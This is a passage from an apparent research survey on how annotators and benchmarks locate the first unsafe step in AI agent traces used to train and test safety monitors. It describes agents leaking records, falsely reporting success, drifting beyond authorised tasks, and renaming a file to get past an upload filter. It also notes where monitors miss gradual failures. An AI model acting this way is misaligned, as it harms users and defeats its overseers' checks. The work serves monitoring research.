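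Showing annotators the agent's thoughts is likely to move the label earlier. Without the thought at step 3 of the invented trace, an annotator would probably wait for the public link at step 5. Whether to show the thoughts depends on the monitor, because annotators should have the same information it will receive. If a company plans to use a monitor that reads only actions, labels based on thoughts will require it to flag steps using information it doesn't have.

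One way to handle hindsight is to collect two labels. The annotator first reads the trace one step at a time and commits to a mark, then reads the ending and records a second mark if the first now seems wrong. The difference between the two shows how much the ending changed the annotator's judgment. Yeadon and colleagues tried something similar with their monitors, which judged each whole solution without the answer, then received the correct answer and could revise. The monitors identified the exact step of the error in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start. Some of that improvement may come from judging each solution twice.

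### The pull of model suggestions

Long traces are tiring to read, so a language model can suggest the step for a person to confirm. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

Qi and colleagues give the most useful figures on this, again for task failure. They gave three models the correct task specification and the details of each failure, and asked them to name the critical step in the failed run. Three annotators then saw the run, the same details and all three suggestions. They labelled each run independently, and the final label was the step that at least two of them chose. Qi and colleagues calculated how often each model's suggestion matched the final label.

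They later tested the same models as automatic fault-finders, this time giving them only the failed trace and the fact that it had failed. The annotators did not work from these answers. The table shows both sets of results.

| Runs | Model | Match with human label: suggestion shown to annotators | Match with human label: separate answer without failure details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (400) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% |
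| Customer service (400) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% |
| Customer service (400) | GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| Coding (86) | GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 10.5% |
| Coding (86) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| Coding (86) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 17.4% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that no single model consistently determined the final labels, and the figures support this. Gemini matched the labels best on customer service and worst on coding, and even in its best result, almost a quarter of the labels differed from its suggestions.

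But the figures don't show how strongly the suggestions influenced the annotators. A 76.8% match with Gemini could mean that Gemini was usually right, that annotators usually followed it, or some of both. Annotators might also have followed whichever step two of the models agreed on, which separate match rates for each model would not reveal.

The GPT-5.4 suggestions that annotators saw matched 55.8% of the coding labels, while its second set of answers, produced without the failure details, matched only 10.5%. Knowing which tests had failed must have helped the model a great deal, but anchoring could also account for part of the difference, because annotators had the suggestions in front of them when they chose their labels.

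To measure how much suggestions influence annotators, a team would need a second group to label the same runs without them. It could also give a third group some deliberately wrong suggestions and count how often annotators accept them. Qi and colleagues had neither group. Until someone runs such a comparison, the safest practice is to show suggestions only after the annotator has recorded an answer.

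### Reading forward and reading backward

An annotator who reads forward starts at step 1, checks whether each step meets the definition given the steps before it, and stops at the first one that does. This practice comes from mathematics. It resembles the work of a monitor and saves the annotator from reading the rest of the trace, but an annotator who hastily marks step 2 will miss a later step that should have been marked instead.

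Li and colleagues have annotators read failed coding runs backward. Annotators start from the failed test and find the step whose action or output produced the error. They then ask which earlier decision led to that step, and keep tracing back until the earlier steps contain no error or the cause is unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. Suppose a test fails because a function is missing. The agent had edited the wrong file at step 20 because it misread an error message at step 12. Before step 12 it had only been exploring, so the annotator marks step 12.

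The two methods give different answers on the invented trace. An annotator who reads forward and looks for the first hazard would go through it like this:

- Steps 1 and 2 are fine, because the agent may search the drive and read the export.
- At step 3 the plan is worrying, but copying a file inside the company breaks no rule.
- At step 4 the agent picks one of the two Danas without checking. An annotator who thinks this already breaks the rule on recipients stops here. Otherwise the agent still has time to ask, and the annotator reads on.
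- At step 5 anyone with the link can open the records, so the annotator stops.

An annotator who reads backward starts from the customer records reaching an outsider:

- The outsider received the link in the email at step 7.
- The link existed because the agent created it at step 5.
- It led to the full file because the agent had decided at step 3 to send that file instead of a summary.
- Reading the export at step 2 was a proper part of the job, so the search ends at step 3.

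The forward reader checks whether each step is itself unsafe and marks step 5, while the backward reader looks for the mistake that led to the harm and marks step 3. Step 3 led to the leak but did not itself expose anything. The backward reader's answer also depends on which harm they start from. If the harm is that the wrong Dana received the email, they trace it from step 7 back to step 4 and stop there.

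Backward reading can miss violations. Suppose that at step 1 the agent had also opened a payroll file it had no permission to read, and then never used it. An annotator reading forward for any breach of the rules would mark step 1, but one tracing back from the leak would miss it because the file played no part in the leak. That is fine for a developer who wants to prevent the next leak, but in a safety benchmark, opening the payroll file may well be the correct answer. Backward reading also doesn't work when the agent breaks a rule and nothing bad happens, because there is no bad outcome to trace back from.

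Forward reading, by contrast, can miss later unsafe steps. An annotator who stops at the payroll file never sees the leak, which is far more serious. A team that wants to know about both has to ask annotators to keep reading after the first mark.

Zhang and colleagues also had language models read failed runs in three ways: the whole log at once, forward one step at a time, or by binary search. Reading forward takes a lot of computation because the model receives the entire prefix again at every step. If the mistake is at step 100, the model reads the equivalent of 5,050 steps to find it.

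Binary search takes less computation. The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left. In the invented trace, it would first decide whether the mistake is in steps 1 to 4. If it says yes because of the plan at step 3, it can no longer choose step 5, and if it says no, it can't go back to step 3. In the algorithm as Zhang and colleagues write it, the model also sees only the part of the log it is examining, so by the end it might see a link being created without knowing what the file contains.

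### Marking every failure, or checking suggested candidates

Barke and colleagues split the work into two phases so that annotators don't stop too early. Annotators first mark every failure, then choose the critical one. For each failure, they write down the step number, a short description and a reason.

In the first phase, annotators would probably list steps 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 of the invented trace, and in the second they would select step 3. The main advantage of keeping the list is that a researcher who later wants the first hazard instead of the critical failure can choose step 5 from the same notes, without anyone rereading the trace. Barke and colleagues also used the notes to develop their categories of failure. They merged similar descriptions until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure, and then finalized the categories.

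In the second phase, annotators have many errors to sort through. In the pilot by Qi and colleagues, the students found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, or more than seven per run. The agents later repaired 61.9% of the non-critical errors. An annotator who marked the first error would therefore often choose one that the agent later repaired. This would matter less for safety, because a violation may still count after the agent has repaired the damage.

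The traces used by Liu and colleagues contain anomalies in how agents carry out tasks, some of which bear on safety. Software first lists candidate steps where an anomaly may begin. It picks out the first action with a side effect, the first write to something external, the first write made while the agent was uncertain, the first sign of an error, and the steps with the highest risk scores. The annotator, in this case a language model, can then accept a candidate, move the onset earlier or later, mark a longer stretch of the trace, or reject the candidate as harmless.

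Using software to pick out candidate steps saves effort on long traces, but it can steer the annotator towards steps that are easy to detect. In the invented trace, the software would flag the file copy at step 3, and probably the link at step 5 and the email at step 7. It could easily miss step 4, where the agent chooses between two contacts, because that choice changes nothing outside the agent. An annotator who checks only the candidates would then never consider the unconfirmed recipient.

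Liu and colleagues had the same model label each trace again with a single prompt, and released only its high-confidence labels. To check some of these, two people labelled the traces themselves without first seeing the model's labels. In 97 of the 103 traces that were anomalous under both the model's labels and the final human labels, the two onsets were at most one step apart. The 103 traces came from a sample of 140 chosen to include rare kinds of anomaly. The larger human-labelled set of 300 traces has no onset labels, so it can't be used to check whether the model found the right step.

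### Three experts and three rounds

Zhang and colleagues describe the whole process for their dataset, Who&When, which has human labels for 184 logs of failed tasks. Of these logs, 126 come from automatically generated teams of agents and have five to ten entries each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 entries.

In the first round, Zhang and colleagues divided the logs equally among the three experts. For each log, the expert named the agent responsible, the step at which it made the decisive error and the reason for the choice, and noted whether they were certain. In the second round, the three experts discussed all the doubtful cases together until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third round, each expert checked another's labels to make sure they were applying the same standard. When they found a problem, they discussed it and relabelled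 the log if necessary.

The written guideline is short and leaves a good deal to judgment. Its main rules are:

- Choose one agent that is directly responsible, allowing "for some subjectivity", and be ready to give reasons.
- Don't be too strict. If one agent repeats work needlessly and another makes a mistake, choose the one that made the mistake.
- If no agent makes an obvious mistake, choose one anyway.
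- If several agents make mistakes, choose the one with the most serious mistake.
- Choose the agent first, and then a step taken by that agent.
- Count the steps from 0.
- Record the time spent, and mark every uncertain answer for later discussion.

A safety team that wants to find the earliest violation should instead have annotators identify the step first, then the agent that took it. The rule that annotators must always blame an agent would also be a poor fit, because an annotator who finds no violation in a supposedly unsafe run should be able to report that.

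The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, or roughly 28 to 55 of the 184 logs. They voted on one another's uncertain labels before discussing them, and disagreed about some. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to runs in which several agents make mistakes, because the experts then have to compare how serious the mistakes are.

The procedure focuses on the labels that experts doubted. When an expert was sure of a label, a colleague checked it in the third round and could already see the answer. This is a reasonable use of limited time, and it catches inconsistent standards. It is less likely to catch confident mistakes, because the second reader starts with a plausible answer and a written reason for it, much like an annotator who has seen a model's suggestion.

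The three experts needed a total of 84.3 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, even though most logs had no more than ten entries. Barke and colleagues report a similar 20 to 24 minutes per trace, and 62.5 hours for all 170. Their total counts only one reading of each trace, although three people independently annotated 30 of them. At these rates, three people who each annotated the same 1,000 traces would need roughly 1,100 to 1,400 hours in total, not counting time spent discussing disagreements.

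## Failures without a single starting step

Some runs would be hard to label even with a precise guideline and unlimited time, because the harm may come from several steps together or from something the agent never did. Benchmark designers have written rules for many of these cases. Some rules pick out a step that matters more than the others, while the rest only ensure that all annotators choose the same step.

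### Harm that builds up over several steps

Suppose an agent at a hospital answers an outside researcher's questions about an anonymous patient. It gives the patient's age at step 2, hometown at step 5 and employer at step 9. Hospital policy allows the agent to release any one of these details, but the three together identify the patient.

Lin and colleagues' safety guideline is to mark the earliest action that crosses the boundary on its own. It fits this case poorly because no single answer does so. An annotator who takes the earlier answers into account would mark step 9. That label is sensible for a monitor, since stopping the agent there protects the patient, but the annotator would choose step 9 only because it came last. If the agent had given the employer first and the age last, the annotator would mark the age.

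Letting annotators mark several steps does not solve this by itself. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers failed tool-use tasks, not safety violations, and marks every step that contributed to a failure. A step counts only if it was wrong given the request and the earlier steps, and the agent did not correct it later. The hospital agent's first two answers were acceptable when it gave them, so only step 9 would count. To record all three steps, a guideline would have to let annotators mark steps that were harmless at the time.

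Preparation is a related problem, in which an earlier step serves a later violation. An agent might remove the word "confidential" from a file's name before publishing the file. Gu and colleagues deal with this by recording the signal step separately from the boundary step. Lin and colleagues give the steps before a hazard a training target that falls with distance from it. If the hazard in the invented trace is the public link at step 5, and the parameter ρ is 2, the targets for the three steps before it are:

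- 1 for step 4, where the agent picks one of the two Danas;
- 0.61 for step 3, where it decides to send the whole file and copies it;
- 0.37 for step 2, where it reads the export.

Step 4 has the highest target of the three, although choosing a recipient did not help create the link and reading the export was a proper part of the job. The targets measure how close the hazard was. That may be enough for training a monitor, but they do not show which steps set up the violation.

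### Checks that the agent never made

An omission does not happen at any particular step. In the invented trace, the agent picks a Dana at step 4 and does not confirm the recipient then or at step 5 or 6.

Wang and colleagues study safety failures that arise without an attacker. When an agent skips a check, they mark the error at the risky action that needed the check. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to transfer 5,000 yuan, and the annotator marks the step where the agent submits the transfer without confirming the account, the amount or the fee. In another, the agent cancels a flight before finding out whether the replacement has a free seat, and the annotator marks the cancellation.

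Beyond consistency, this rule makes sense because the agent can make the check at any time before the risky action. Once it takes that action, it can no longer correct the omission. In the invented trace, the rule places the failure to confirm the recipient at step 7, when the agent sends the email.

The rule doesn't identify a first unsafe step when the missing action has no deadline. Suppose an agent notices a suspicious login while tidying an inbox and never tells the user, and no later action depends on the warning. An annotator could mark either the step where the agent saw the login or the last step of the run, so the guideline would have to specify which.

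Wang and colleagues have a separate rule for an agent that has already received an error message. If a payment times out and the agent arranges shipment without checking whether the money arrived, the annotator marks the decision to continue rather than the timeout, because the agent didn't cause the timeout and a careful agent could have stopped there.

### False assumptions that surface late

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to review a user's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and made up the charges. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. An annotator who noticed the problem in the post and marked that step would place the failure 50 steps too late.

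Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs by six models on long desktop tasks. These were task failures, and graduate students in AI labelled them. The students recorded two positions for each run. The root-cause step, *t*ᵣ, is the earliest action that the agent does not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. The recognition step, *t*ₑ, is where the agent first explicitly recognizes its own failure. The delay is

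*h* = *t*ₑ − *t*ᵣ,

and it stays blank if the agent never recognizes the failure.

About four-fifths of the root causes were mistakes in perception, in planning or in judging when to stop, rather than slips such as clicking the wrong button. These mistakes went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps, and 60.0% surfaced only at the final step. Wang and colleagues' three-step tolerance would not cover the typical distance between a mistake and its visible effect.

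In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues replayed each failed run up to the root cause or some way past it, then let the same model continue without telling it that anything was wrong. A language model judged whether the agent's written reasoning showed that it had noticed the problem. The agents noticed in 19.8% to 37.7% of runs, depending on the model. Agents that resumed right after the root cause and noticed the problem took an average of 9.3 to 42.1 steps to do so.

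These averages exclude every run in which the agent noticed nothing, so they make the agents look quicker than they were. The positions are also less certain than they appear, because Hu and colleagues report how often annotators agreed that a run had completed its task, but not how often they agreed on the root-cause step.

Recording both the root cause and the recognition step is still useful. The root cause is where a repair has to begin. In the runs where the mistake had spread from one application to another, no agent recovered without going back to the application where the mistake began. The recognition step shows what the agent knew. If an agent realizes at step 20 that it sent a file to the wrong person at step 12, annotators should judge its behaviour after step 20 separately, because it then knows about the mistake. But the recognition step should not replace the onset, since an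 agent that never noticed its violations would then have no unsafe steps.

### Repeated, blocked and reversed actions

If an agent searches for a document, finds nothing, and runs the same search five more times, the repetition is a mistake even though the first, identical search was not. Yeh and colleagues do not mark the first unsuccessful query or any attempt to rephrase it, but they mark every later query that repeats the first or means the same thing. The earliest marked step is therefore the second attempt, when the agent had evidence that the query did not work.

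This rule needs care in safety work. If an agent tries to open a forbidden file and is refused, the first attempt may be innocent, because the agent may have had no way of knowing about the restriction. Further attempts are harder to excuse. But if the agent's instructions had already named the file as off limits, the first attempt was a violation too. The annotator has to look for the point in the prefix where the agent could first have known about the restriction.

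Marking every repetition can also give one fault a lot of weight. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that acted as if a command was still running when the terminal was idle. It waited 96 times in a row, until it ran out of steps. If annotators applied the rule for repeated queries to these waits, they would mark 95 steps. A monitor that stopped the agent at the first repetition would have acted at the ideal moment but caught only about 1% of the marked steps. Recording the loop as one failure with a beginning and an end would be fairer.

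Hu and colleagues classify 12.7% of their failures as running out of steps, and their format requires a root-cause step for each. Some of these runs may contain an early action that wasted most of the step budget. In others, the agent may have been slow throughout, so that no single action made the task impossible.

Annotators can label an action even if the system blocks it. Under the rules from Wang and colleagues, an agent makes a mistake when it tries to edit a document it can only read. If it then tells the user that the edit succeeded, it makes a second mistake at a later step. Labeling attempts also helps when an agent gets around a block. If a filter stops an agent from uploading customer records, and the agent then renames the file and uploads it, a label based only on completed actions would mark the successful upload as the first mistake and miss the earlier attempt.

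Researchers disagree more about actions that the agent later reverses. Yeh and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both leave out errors that the agent later corrects, which is reasonable when the question is why a task failed. But correcting a leak may not undo the harm. If an agent publishes a file at step 6 and removes it at step 8, somebody may have downloaded it at step 7. A safety label should therefore stay at step 6, with a separate field for the removal and, if access records are available, for whether anyone opened the file.

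### Several violations in one run

Wang and colleagues describe a travel agent that makes an invalid tool call at step 7. At step 23 it makes an unrelated mistake, cancelling a meeting that the user has just told it not to cancel. A benchmark that marked only the first mistake would miss the cancellation, which is more serious. Wang and colleagues mark both. Their benchmark has 978 risky steps in 430 unsafe traces, or about 2.3 per trace, partly because they planted one to three failures in each synthetic trace.

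They use a different rule when several violations fall on the same step. Each risky step receives one main type, and annotators take the first of these that applies:

1. Goal: the user did not authorize the action.
2. Capability: the available tools or permissions do not support it.
3. Factual: the agent has misread or invented a fact about the outside world.
4. Procedural: the agent skipped a required check or confirmation.
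5. State: the agent is wrong about what it has already done or whether it worked.

For example, a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and the agent misreads the price of one and books it without confirming the dates. The annotator records a goal violation, because the user never asked for a booking. Wang and colleagues stress that the order is not a ranking by severity. It makes annotators choose the same type, though the other two are not recorded, and it does not affect the position of the label.

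Even a list of violations can be incomplete. In a banking trace from the same benchmark, the agent reports a rent payment of $1,200 as $1,300 at step 11. Later, a request to update the user's address times out, and at step 21 the agent moves on to another change without checking. At the end, it tells the user the address update succeeded. The annotation rules call for a separate label on a false report, but Wang and colleagues list only steps 11 and 21 as planted risks.

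The counterfactual test that Zhang and colleagues use for failed tasks can also fail to identify any step when a run contains independent mistakes. Suppose a report needs two figures, and the agent gets one wrong at step 4 and the other at step 9. Correcting only one still leaves the report wrong, so neither step passes the test unless correcting step 4 is assumed to correct everything after it too. Yeh and colleagues dropped the requirement that one correction should rescue the run, partly because annotators cannot check it in practice. Under their definition, annotators would mark both steps. Their 88 failed runs have an average of 1.56 marked steps and a maximum of 12.

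Hu and colleagues instead change the trace, repairing unrelated earlier slips until only one root cause is left before the agent takes over. This tests recovery more cleanly, because a failure to recover can't be blamed on another mistake. But it doesn't solve the labelling problem, since an annotator who receives an unedited log still has to decide how to treat the slips.

### Responsibility shared between agents

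Suppose a research agent passes a customer file to an email agent and wrongly states at step 6 that a manager has approved its release. The email agent sends the file to an outside address at step 9. Only the email exposes the customer's records, but the email agent has a reasonable basis for sending it, given what the research agent said.

Whether step 9 counts as a mistake depends on whose information the annotator uses. Yeh and colleagues require a marked step to be wrong given the prefix. In the whole trace, the prefix shows that no manager approved the file, so sending it was wrong. But the email agent may have received only the research agent's message, which would have made sending the file the right choice. This problem does not arise in the single-agent runs that Yeh and colleagues annotated, but it will whenever one agent hands work to another.

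Zhang and colleagues require annotators to choose one agent, which hides that the failure needed both. It would be better to record where the harm occurred separately from who was responsible. The boundary step is 9, because a monitor should have blocked the email there. The responsibility field should contain the research agent and step 6. If the email agent had its own duty to check approvals, the field should include both agents.

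### Four ways to record a hard case

Annotators can record such a case as one step, a set of steps, an interval, or an unsafe run whose start they cannot locate. The table applies each format to steps 3 to 5 of the invented trace.

| Format | Possible record | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, chosen by a tie-breaking rule | Step 5, as the first exposure | A single position that is easy to compare and score | The other candidates, and how close the decision was |
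| Set of steps | Step 3 (bad plan), step 4 (recipient not confirmed), step 5 (public link) | Separate mistakes, including later and more serious ones | How the steps are related, unless annotators add links between them |
| Interval | Steps 3 to 5 | The earliest and latest plausible positions, or the length of a continuing failure | Which steps inside it matter |
| Cannot be located | Unsafe, with no position | The verdict, without false precision | Anything the annotator did know about the position |

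A tie-breaking rule is the natural choice when a monitor needs one target, but it can produce agreement between annotators who see the run differently. Under a "choose the earliest" rule, two people may both mark step 3, one because she thinks the plan was a violation and the other because he could not decide between steps 3 and 5. Asking annotators for a short written reason would reveal the difference.

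A set of step numbers suits runs with several separate failures, but it does not show whether one mistake led to another. In one run from Yeh and colleagues, the agent invents something at step 7, which leads to another error at step 9. A developer needs to know about this link because correcting step 7 might remove both errors. In the travel trace, by contrast, correcting the faulty tool call would not have saved the meeting.

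An interval label of steps 3 to 5 may mean that the onset lies somewhere in that range or that the run was going wrong throughout it. The 96 waits are an interval of the second kind, and their start and end are certain. Dataset creators should specify which meaning they use, because an alarm in the middle of the interval is a good result under the first meaning but may be late under the second.

Liu and colleagues, whose labels for anomalies in tool-use tasks come mostly from a language model, allow a span when a single onset is not enough, and accept a coarse one if the evidence does not support a finer one. Their annotation form also has three separate onset fields: the earliest step at which someone could usefully rewind the agent, the earliest harmful step, and the earliest step at which the agent's stored information becomes corrupted. This is a good way to keep different events separate.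 The released labels, however, include only the earliest harmful step and a list of steps that serve as evidence, so users of the data cannot tell a sudden failure from a gradual one by its onset label.

When only the position of the first unsafe step is in doubt, Liu and colleagues leave it blank and keep the rest of the label. If there are other problems too, they move the trace to a separate group for review. That group holds 866 of their 31,264 traces, but it includes traces with other faults, such as broken records, so the figure does not measure how often the first unsafe step was impossible to locate.

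In some failed runs, no step by the agent is to blame. Yeh and colleagues removed 12 of their 100 failed traces for this reason, mainly because a search service timed out whatever the agent asked. Annotators should therefore be able to choose "cannot be located" as an answer and give a reason, instead of leaving the field blank. A blank could mean that the run was safe, that the annotator ran out of time, that the log was incomplete or that no step qualified.

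### Missing evidence, or no single answer

When two annotators can't agree on where a failure started, they may lack information, or the failure may have no single starting step even with all the information available. To tell these cases apart, they can ask what additional record would settle the disagreement.

Steps 3 to 5 of the invented trace can be read either way. Suppose first that the annotators have only the agent's log and cannot see who has access to the project folder or the link. Several facts could then move the label:

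- If the consultant's firm already has access to the project folder, copying the file there at step 3 exposed the records.
- If the user had named the right Dana in an earlier message, step 4 was not a violation.
- If the link at step 5 works only for employees, creating it exposed nothing, and the onset must come later.

On this reading, the chosen definition gives a right answer, but the annotators don't know it yet. A temporary label of steps 3 to 5 would reflect their uncertainty, though it should extend to step 7 if the link may be restricted. Someone with access to the permission settings could replace this range with a single step.

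Now suppose that both annotators know all the relevant facts. The folder is internal, the link is open to anyone who has it, and nobody outside the company opens the file before the email arrives. One annotator still marks the plan at step 3, and the other marks the exposure at step 5. More log entries could not settle the disagreement, because the annotators already agree about every event. There is no fact about which step is the onset until the guideline defines whether "unsafe" refers to the plan or to the exposure.

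An interval is a poor record of this second situation because it implies that the true answer lies somewhere inside it. An interval from step 3 to step 5 would include step 4, where neither annotator thinks the leak began. Labeling step 3 as the signal and step 5 as the hazard would record everything the annotators agree on.

Even with a definition, it can be hard to pick a single first unsafe step. In the hospital example, suppose that 9,000 people match the patient's age, 300 of them live in the right town, and four of those work for the right employer. Each answer makes the patient easier to identify. If hospital policy forbids narrowing the field to fewer than ten people, step 9 is the first unsafe step. But if the policy only forbids making a patient "identifiable", one annotator may think that 300 candidates are already too few, and no one could prove her wrong even with a complete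 record of the run. Rerunning an agent from successive steps can show a similar pattern, with the chance of a good outcome falling gradually rather than all at once.

The two situations call for different remedies. If an annotator writes "need the folder permissions", someone can look up the record. A note such as "the policy does not say how few people is too few" identifies a gap in the rules, which the people who wrote the policy should fill. If the annotators instead discuss the case until they agree on step 5, the dataset will contain a definite label for a boundary that the hospital never set.

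## Traces built around a planted unsafe step

A benchmark designer can choose the unsafe step first and then write or generate a trace around it. Because the designer already knows where the step is, other people only have to check its position, rather than search a finished run for it. The method also supplies examples that are otherwise hard to get. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of a monitor that checks tool calls before they run, argues that real unsafe runs are too rare to train such a monitor at scale.

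### Planting failures in safe traces

Wang and colleagues built most of their HINTBench benchmark in this way. They began with 30 hand-written descriptions of environments such as a bank or a travel-booking service. Each describes the available tools, what they return and what they cannot do. The rest of the process goes like this:

1. They sample some of the tools and generate a user request.
2. They produce a skeleton of a safe run, with the order of the tool calls, the environment's replies and the changes in the state of the task.
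3. A model expands the skeleton into a full trace. Software and a model check it for invalid calls, contradictions and unnatural language.
4. To make an unsafe trace, a model proposes places in a safe one where a failure could go, and what type each could be. Wang and colleagues sample one to three of these and change the agent's action, tool call, report or record of its progress there.
5. They expand the changed skeleton into a new trace. Automatic checks confirm that the intended failures appear at the intended steps.
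6. Three people independently accept or reject the result.

The three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidates. They unanimously accepted 685, unanimously rejected 131 and disagreed on the other 331. Pairs of annotators agreed 80.76% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.54. Wang and colleagues selected 400 unsafe and 136 safe traces for the benchmark, all from the 685 accepted unanimously. They also added 60 traces reconstructed from patterns found in safety audits of office agents.

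The agreement figures measure how often people agreed that a trace was fit to use, not how often they would have marked the same step. An annotator might reject a trace because the planted step is in the wrong place, the dialogue is clumsy, or the failure is the wrong type. Safe candidates have no unsafe step to locate. Two annotators who accept the same unsafe trace might have marked different steps if they had searched for themselves. Better evidence about position comes from three other people, who looked for the risky steps without seeing the answers and usually came within three steps of them.

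Requiring unanimous acceptance removes many bad traces, but it also removes the 29% of candidates on which people disagreed. If they disagreed on some of those because the failure had no clear start, the benchmark contains too few cases where the onset is hard to label.

A trace's list of violations may be incomplete even when every annotator accepts the trace. All three annotators accepted the banking trace, although its list of planted failures omits the false report at the end. That report doesn't change which step is the first unsafe one because it comes after the planted failures, but an unplanned violation before them would.

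### Keeping the earlier steps fixed

When a model rewrites a trace to fit a planted unsafe step, it can accidentally introduce an earlier violation. Suppose a designer wants the invented trace to become unsafe at step 5, where the agent creates the public link. The designer starts with a safe run in which the agent writes a summary at step 3 and confirms the recipient at step 4. To make the link believable, the model might add a decision at step 3 to send the whole file, or leave out the confirmation at step 4. Step 5 would still be the first unsafe step in the designer's records, but an annotator could reasonably mark step 3 or 4.

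The data generator for StepGuard reduces this danger by reusing the earlier steps. Zheng and colleagues first have a planner write the tool calls, the limits on their parameters and the source of each value. The plan marks one action as the first unsafe one. If a plan has no unique unsafe action, they discard it and sample another. A simulator then plays out the plan. When the risk comes from something the agent reads, such as instructions hidden in a tool's reply, the simulator makes sure the agent has it in view when choosing the marked action.

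Zheng and colleagues then return to the point just before that action and generate two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses to take the action and one in which it recognises the risk and continues the task more safely. They also generate a separate harmless trace that uses the same tools, so that the monitor does not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

The safe continuations also help check the label. They share every step before the designated action with the unsafe trace, so an earlier violation would make them unsafe too. For example, if the invented trace had planted continuations from step 5, both safe versions would contain the plan to send the whole file at step 3, and anyone who considers that plan unsafe would have to reject them too.

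In StepGuard, the check is mostly automatic. Software examines the format of the tool calls and the source of their parameters, and a language model judges whether the designated action is correct and the scenario realistic. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain errors inherited from the model that annotated it. With the number of examples held constant, adding labels for partial traces raised the monitor's average accuracy at judging whole traces from 80.4% to 83.8% on three safety benchmarks. This shows that the labels are useful for training, but does not test whether they mark the right steps.

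### Dangers planted long before they take effect

*ATBench* uses matched safe and unsafe versions of long traces in which the danger develops over time. A setup episode gives the agent something, such as a permission or a tool's output, and a later exploit episode depends on it instead of introducing a new trigger. The agent acts on the earlier material in the unsafe version, while in the safe version it has the same history but refuses, checks first or otherwise avoids the danger.

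Suppose a user gives an agent access to a payroll folder to fix a formula. Much later, the agent uses that access to tell a colleague what someone else earns. The planted unsafe step is the disclosure, because the safe version of the trace also includes the permission and the formula work. A designer who wanted to label the first sign of danger would still have to decide whether any earlier step was a warning sign.

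Five reviewers audited all 1,000 traces in ATBench. Two independently checked each trace, and a third settled any disagreement. The audit changed the safe or unsafe verdict on only five traces, but corrected 165 category labels across 129 traces, about a quarter of the unsafe ones. These labels name the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the harm. The generator selected all three before producing each trace, so the corrections suggest that a trace can turn out unsafe as planned without failing in the planned way. The reviewers did not check the position of the unsafe step, because the benchmark has no step labels.

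### Whether a reader can recover the planted step

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a language model could find a planted step without being told where it was. The study concerns agents that depart from the task a user authorised, which need not be a safety violation. For example, an agent asked to fix one setting might go on to review the whole configuration.

The language model Claude Opus 4.6 carried out tasks involving desktop software, financial documents and a clinical database. It worked in the software environments of existing benchmarks, so its actions were actually executed. He and colleagues made each drifting run from a faithful run. They kept everything before step *d* identical, byte for byte, and at step *d* gave the agent a directive that led it away from the task.

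In one pair of traces, the agent spends the first four steps navigating Chrome's privacy and security settings. At step 5, the drifting agent takes the expected safe-browsing action but adds a command involving one of Chrome's internal pages. He et al. checked every trace by hand and regenerated about 15% of them.

They then sampled 21 of their 81 drifting traces, seven from each environment. They gave GPT-5.4 the agent's role, its task and the sequence of actions, and asked it to mark the onset. It chose the planted step in 63.2% of cases and came within one step in 84.2%. Its average error was 0.58 steps.

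These figures do not fit 21 traces, where 13 exact matches would be 61.9% and 14 would be 66.7%. All three figures fit 19 traces, with 12 exact matches, 16 answers within one step and a total error of 11 steps, so two traces seem to be missing from the calculation. If the model failed on both, the exact-match rate would fall to 57.1% and the within-one-step rate to 76.2%.

Of the seven answers that missed, four were off by one step. The other three were off by seven steps in total, so two must have been off by two steps and one by three. This is a good result, but the sample is small. With 12 exact matches out of 19, a 95% confidence interval for the exact-match rate runs from about 41% to 81%. The traces are also short, averaging about eight steps across the whole collection, so as many as three of the eight positions can be within one step of the right answer.

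He and colleagues present the comparison as a test of reliability, but it compares the planted position with one chosen by a model and does not measure agreement between human annotators. Two people might agree on a step other than the planted one, or disagree on traces where the model easily finds the planted step. The test shows how often this model recovered the planted position, but not whether the misses came from the model's mistakes or from labels that a careful person would also dispute.

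Some of the misses could come from the labelling rule. He and colleagues define the onset as the first operational step that departs from the authorised role, goal or evidence. A preparatory step does not count unless it changes the authorised course of the run by itself. Suppose the agent receives the directive at step 5, opens a menu it needed anyway, and makes the unauthorised change at step 6. The onset would be step 5 according to how the trace was built, but step 6 under the rule. This may be rare, because He and colleagues' manual checks were meant to confirm that the onset label matched the planted departure, but two sensible readings could easily differ by one step in this way.

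### How planted failures differ from real ones

A planted step can be easier to spot than a real failure. In the HINTBench trace with the wrongly cancelled meeting, the user approves the cancellation and withdraws that approval in the same message. Real users change their minds, but such an abrupt reversal draws attention to whatever the agent does next.

The drift traces may have a similar problem. He and colleagues built a monitor that uses a language model to interpret each step, and recorded when it raised an alarm. With Qwen3.5-9B as that model, the alarm came exactly at the planted step in all 30 clinical traces. In the Chrome trace, the monitor's measure of departure from the task rose from 0.00 at step 4 to 0.93 at step 5. The monitor may simply be good at this, but one would also expect results like these if the planted steps were unusually abrupt. The alarm came exactly at the planted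 step less often in the financial traces (70.4%) and the desktop traces (29.2%).

He and colleagues also built 87 traces with less distinct failures. In these, the agent seems to make progress but leaves part of the task unfinished, relies on weak evidence or keeps working after it has finished. For instance, it sets the computer's volume as requested and then keeps checking the setting. The same monitor caught 78 of the 81 drifting traces but only 27 of these 87. He and colleagues attribute the difference largely to environments that do not show clearly when a task is complete. A monitor that catches sharp departures may still miss failures that look like normal work.

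Construction methods can also exclude gradual failures. Zheng and colleagues discard plans without a unique unsafe action, so a trace in which an agent identifies a patient through several individually harmless answers would be hard to include. A monitor trained only on traces with one clear unsafe step could learn that every failure has one.

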